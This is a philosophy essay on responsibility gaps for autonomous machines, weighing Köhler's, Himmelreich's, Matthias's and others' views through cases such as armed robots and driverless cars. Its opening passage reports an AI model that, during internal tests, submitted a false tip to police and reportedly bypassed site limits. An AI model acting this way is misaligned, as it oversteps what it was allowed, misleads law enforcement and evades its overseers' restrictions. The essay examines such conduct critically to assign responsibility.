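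Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company says it told the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or submit "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also said, in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

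Whether this was supervised agency depends on how broadly "supervised" is defined. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have been watching in a way that could have stopped the form from going out. But Nyholm uses the word broadly enough to include engineers who review a system's performance and change it afterwards, and in that sense Anthropic did supervise the model, though slowly. It eventually found the tip and, as Fortune reports, began changing the model's training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

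Köhler's thesis can still apply if we call the model unsupervised, because the poor supervision was part of the fault and no reason to think that nobody is responsible. If a handler lets an attack dog loose in a park and goes to lunch, and the dog bites someone, we blame the handler for leaving it unsupervised. Danaher quotes Schaerer and colleagues, who proposed in 2009 that owners of semi-autonomous machines should be liable for "negligent supervision", as owners of domestic animals are. Such blame depends on whether someone could reasonably have supervised the system. Matthias's elevators may run too fast for anyone to follow, but Anthropic could have withheld web access in July, as it did in October, or made the model stop before submitting a form.

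Köhler's norms apply readily to the rest of the case, though he does not apply them to it himself. They require a designer to install safety measures against foreseeable harm and a user to know the risks of the task. They apply even if Anthropic did not foresee a false murder tip in particular, because anyone who sends a model to random pages on the live web can expect it to come across forms that real people read. The list of forbidden actions also indicates that the company had thought about related risks. According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, posted on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company thinks clearer limits in the task instructions might have prevented some of the failures it describes. The summary adds that vague tasks come up every day in real use, so instructions cannot be the only safeguard.

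Anthropic could reply that the instructions were good enough, since any sensible person would see that a false tip to the police is destructive. If it had hired a student to try out web pages and the student had invented a sighting, we would mostly blame the student, as we blame Jones. But a minimal agent cannot take the blame for misreading an instruction, so on Köhler's view its user has to allow for misreadings, just as a handler has to know which commands the dog confuses.

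It is less clear how much blame is due. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that the incidents of this kind it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, though Anthropic can take no credit for the label that kept it from investigators. Had detectives received the tip, they might have wasted time on it or raised a family's hopes. By Köhler's norms, responsibility depends partly on the size of the risk and the harm that might follow, so Anthropic could be at fault for taking the risk even though little came of it. Blame is hard to divide within the company because it isn't clear from the public accounts who wrote the instructions or who was supposed to review the results.

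The delay in telling the police is simpler. For 72 days Anthropic did not know about the tip, which is a failure of monitoring unless finding it sooner would have taken unreasonable effort. Anthropic then knew about it for nine days before telling the police. It may have had good reasons to investigate first, but the decision to wait was entirely human, so the model's autonomy cannot excuse those nine days.

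## An armed robot and a careful carmaker: harm that nobody could foresee

The norms that Köhler carries over from attack dogs require makers and users to guard against harm they can foresee. Anthropic could have foreseen something like the false tip. But a learning system may also do harm that nobody would have thought of, however careful they were. If people are responsible for their instruments only when they neglected something they should have considered, nobody is responsible for this harm, and the responsibility gap returns for exactly the machines Matthias worried about.

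Köhler replies that "nobody could foresee it" can mean either that nobody can predict what the system will do at all, or that the system is reliable but nobody can completely rule out a harmful result. He thinks makers and users can be responsible in both cases.

### Chess engines, armed robots and a galloping pet

A strong chess engine plays moves that no human could predict. This is harmless, because all it can do is move pieces on a board. But Köhler calls it reckless for an army to send an armed robot against enemy soldiers, knowing that nobody can predict whether or how it will carry out the task. He holds the robot's designers and users responsible if it ends badly. Not knowing what the robot would do doesn't excuse them, because they knew it was unpredictable. Similarly, a doctor who injects a patient with an untested drug can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't know its effects.

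Miller's conclusion in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) fits this verdict, though he is discussing weapons policy, not Köhler's account. He would prohibit weapons that operate without any human oversight, but thinks some weapons with a human supervisor may be acceptable under restrictive conditions.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how we describe it. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that can change the way it walks. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody, because the development was unforeseeable. Anyone who sells a machine that changes its own gait, for use in homes with children, can foresee that it might knock a child over, even if perhaps nobody could have foreseen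 the galloping. A speed limit would have prevented the injury, and the maker could have thought of one without foreseeing that the robot would gallop.

This move has a limit, because every harm is foreseeable if we describe it as "something going wrong", and nobody can act on a description that vague. A harm counts against the maker only if the maker could have foreseen it in enough detail to take a precaution or decide not to sell the machine.

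### The risk that remains in a reliable system

Carmakers usually choose algorithms that they can train to give dependable results, then test and modify the car until they are reasonably confident in it. Some risk remains, as it does with a well-trained attack dog. Köhler says that people who know of such a risk are often responsible if something goes wrong, and that users of potentially dangerous AI ought to know of it. As with the dog, whether anyone is responsible depends on the risk, the possible harm and the designers' care. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident. Nobody is responsible for it, and he denies that this leaves a responsibility gap.

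Matthias also accepts that some accidents are blameless, such as the loss of the remotely steered Mars vehicle. He says society bears their cost collectively, for instance through taxes and insurance. Yet he treats the loss of the learning vehicle as a responsibility gap rather than another blameless accident. He might defend this by saying that a learning machine makes mistakes by design, whereas the sandstorm was bad luck. That difference is real, but it suggests that the makers bear more responsibility, because they accepted the mistakes in advance.

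His medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no experienced pathologist is available, raises the same doubt. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks we can't justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if everybody knew the program's limitations beforehand. He adds in a footnote that society as a whole has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But it is then hard to see where the gap is, because people knew about the false alarms, preferred them to missed cancers and could explain their good reason to a patient who received a wrong diagnosis.

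Matthias would resist this line of thought. He sets aside the decision to sell a risky elevator, and remarks that there may have been no safe system to sell instead. He also denies that statistics settle who is responsible, since errors remain possible even if 97 per cent of elevators operate within one per cent of their best performance. He is right that we can't work out from this figure who is to blame for stranding the executive on a particular afternoon, but it is evidence of what the manufacturer knew when it sold the elevator. On Köhler's account, the manufacturer's responsibility lies in the sale, so we can't set the sale aside.

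### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, had already worked out an answer of this kind, and Köhler refers to it. In his main example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control. He then says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions:

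1. If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test the commander doesn't control the bombing of these soldiers, because in similar situations the drone would have bombed someone else or nobody. But the commander does control the broader outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk of harm by deciding whether to deploy the drone, and can be responsible for taking that risk.

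Himmelreich compares this with a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which of them dies but is obviously responsible. The comparison is too favourable to his case, because the killer controls whether somebody dies. The commander's broader outcome includes missions on which nobody is hurt, so controlling it only means controlling whether the drone flies. His other example is closer. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have decided well and deserve no blame, but she still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

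Himmelreich expects commanders to meet the foresight condition as well. Anyone can foresee that a drone, like a human soldier, will sometimes attack the wrong people, and armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. He thinks the same reasoning covers a drone that knowingly attacks people it shouldn't, as in Sparrow's example. Sparrow could reply that Himmelreich has found someone to answer for sending the drone, not for the decision to kill these soldiers, which is what he wanted.

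That reply is fair, and Himmelreich more or less accepts it. He points out that three claims can't all be true: the commander doesn't control this particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for this bombing. He rejects the third. Other philosophers reject the requirement of control, for example by tracing responsibility for a harm back to an earlier choice, as we do with the driver who has epilepsy and drives anyway.

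Köhler seems to want more than Himmelreich offers, because he holds the user of a partly random machine responsible for the harm itself and not just for taking the risk. He can say this if he adopts a weaker notion of control or traces responsibility back to an earlier choice, but he doesn't choose between them. The difference between responsibility for the harm and responsibility for the risk may not matter much for blame. It matters more to the soldiers' families, who want someone to answer for these deaths. If two commanders send out identical drones and only one drone kills anyone, both took the same risk, but the families of the dead will want an answer from the commander who sent that drone.

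### Ten expected deaths

The difference between a harm and a risk matters when a company sells many machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car kills someone once in every million trips on average, and that a carmaker's customers make ten million trips a year. A passenger who takes the car to the shops imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death, which few people would call reckless. Even a thousand trips carry only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death.

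For the company, the expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a year. If the crashes are independent, the chance of a year without deaths is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. So the company can be almost certain that somebody will die, even though it can't foresee who.

Harm counts as an accident only if the risk was low, but Köhler doesn't say whether to measure the risk by the trip or by the fleet. His comparison of the dog with the machine concerns a single use. It seems sensible to judge people by the decisions they make. A passenger decides about one trip, and is probably blameless if the company was honest about the danger. The company has to defend ten deaths a year, because it decides about the whole fleet.

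If human drivers would have killed thirty people on the same trips, and no affordable change would make the cars safer, the company may deserve no blame. But if a cheap sensor would have prevented five of the ten deaths, the company is at fault, even if nobody can say which five people it would have saved. Himmelreich's approach is useful here because it lets us blame the company for the needless risk without first proving that it caused a particular death.

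### Is "accident" only another name for the gap?

In the version where the company did everything right, ten people are dead and perhaps nobody is at fault. Like proponents of the gap argument, Köhler thinks nobody is responsible, but he denies that anybody ought to be, and so rejects the argument's first step for these cases. He bases this on how we already judge other instruments, not on the word "accident". If a brake fails because of a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, we don't insist that somebody must be to blame, and he sees no reason to treat an instrument differently because it is an agent.

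This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine's agency makes the difference. It is less convincing in the case of the carmaker, which expected about ten deaths and earned money from the cars. In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) describe a system that does harm nobody could have foreseen, even though its makers developed it carefully and tested it diligently. They observe that such cases differ from pure accidents or acts of nature because people design, test and deploy the system, and some of them benefit from it. Most people therefore feel that someone should be responsible.

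Two years earlier, Köhler had called it unfitting to see a gap where everyone took due care. The later paper is consistent with this, since it reports a common judgement and leaves open whether gaps exist. But anyone who relies on the earlier reply now has to explain why the common judgement is wrong.

In the later paper, Himmelreich and Köhler also argue that whether there are gaps depends largely on what we mean by responsibility, and that we should choose the meaning that best serves our purposes. They list six purposes: to assess people by their conduct, to find out who must explain and justify what happened, to teach and communicate moral norms, to determine what people deserve, to give them incentives, and to settle who pays compensation. They compare a concept of responsibility that requires strong control, which they find in Matthias and Sparrow, with Nyholm's, which requires only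 that people start, supervise and manage the machine. In their view, Nyholm's concept serves these purposes about as well or better, and it leaves no gap.

Köhler surprisingly defends Nyholm's concept after attacking Nyholm's account of collaboration, but most of the comparison relies on supervision. The paper also groups *Instrumental Robots* with views that replace control with some other relation, although Köhler had noted in that earlier work that his reply to the foresight objection doesn't require him to give up control.

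Desert is the hardest of the six purposes for them. They imagine a machine with a button that has a very small chance of killing someone and no other use. Whoever presses it and kills a person seems to deserve blame, despite having so little control over the result. The example shows that a tiny risk doesn't excuse a pointless act, but the careful carmaker's cars take people where they want to go and may save lives. It is much easier to show that the carmaker must explain itself than that it deserves blame. So perhaps nobody deserves blame for the ten deaths, although somebody has to answer for them.

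### Do the blameless cases matter?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that gaps arise and thinks they would be fairly harmless if they did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can't control, without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and Königs cites *Instrumental Robots* among the works that make this point about negligence. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He asks what careful conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and thinks nobody has answered clearly. He also sees no danger that gaps will encourage carelessness, since careless people remain to blame.

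Königs is less convincing about war. He suggests, against Sparrow, that we could find other ways to show respect for enemies killed by autonomous weapons, such as monuments or a minute of silence. But a family could have such a monument and still not know who decided that their son should die.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues against Königs, so his paper bears on Köhler only indirectly. He says that a gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, and that nobody could accept that there is a "responsibility problem" but deny that it is a problem. Königs had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he writes that if a gap by definition means that somebody ought to be responsible, then his claim is simply that there are no gaps. Köhler likewise says that there are no such gaps in the case of accidents.

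Champagne's other objection is more serious. He argues that even a careful manufacturer cannot foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does, because the robot makes its own decisions and the manufacturer has no causal link to them. He compares such a robot to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys, and asks whether we would give police officers a gun like that. Presumably we would not, and this is why we would blame whoever handed it out. Champagne allows that we could refuse to release such robots, or demand that the people who release them answer for the results. He also has in mind a kind of autonomy that resembles free will, which is much stronger than anything Köhler ascribes to present systems.

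In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that harm by AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He takes up Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver dismissed this as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener infers that the driver must answer to the parents by explaining what happened, assuring them that he took care and perhaps apologising. More generally, Kiener holds that people are answerable if they caused a kind of harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. With a driverless vehicle, those who might be answerable include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

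Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as a genuine form of responsibility. A compliance officer also may not have "caused" a crash in the way the lorry driver did. But if Kiener is right about the driver, Köhler goes too far when he says that nobody is responsible for an accident. Even if nobody is to blame, the carmaker can't treat the ten deaths as unconnected to it.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think that either nobody is to blame for a harm, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. This is close to Köhler's view, but adds regulators. They think the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, and they speak of a "control gap" when it isn't. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial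 agents*, describe this gap as a discrepancy between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or emulate. In the case of the cars, we can ask before anyone dies whether one death in a million trips is acceptable. If a regulator approved that figure too readily, the deaths may be someone's fault even if the company followed every rule.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues against both calling the responsibility gap intractable and dismissing it as a false problem. It distinguishes four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to each other what their systems did. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get such an explanation from officials. In an active responsibility gap, designers and users don't recognise or fulfil their duties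 to prevent harm.

Köhler mainly addresses culpability. His norms also cover what designers and users should do to prevent harm, but not how to get them to do it. He says little about explanation, which may be what the families of the ten victims most want once they accept that nobody was careless. The carmaker can tell them why it thought the cars were safe enough to sell, but it may not be able to tell them why the car failed to brake if the decision came from a neural network that nobody can interpret.
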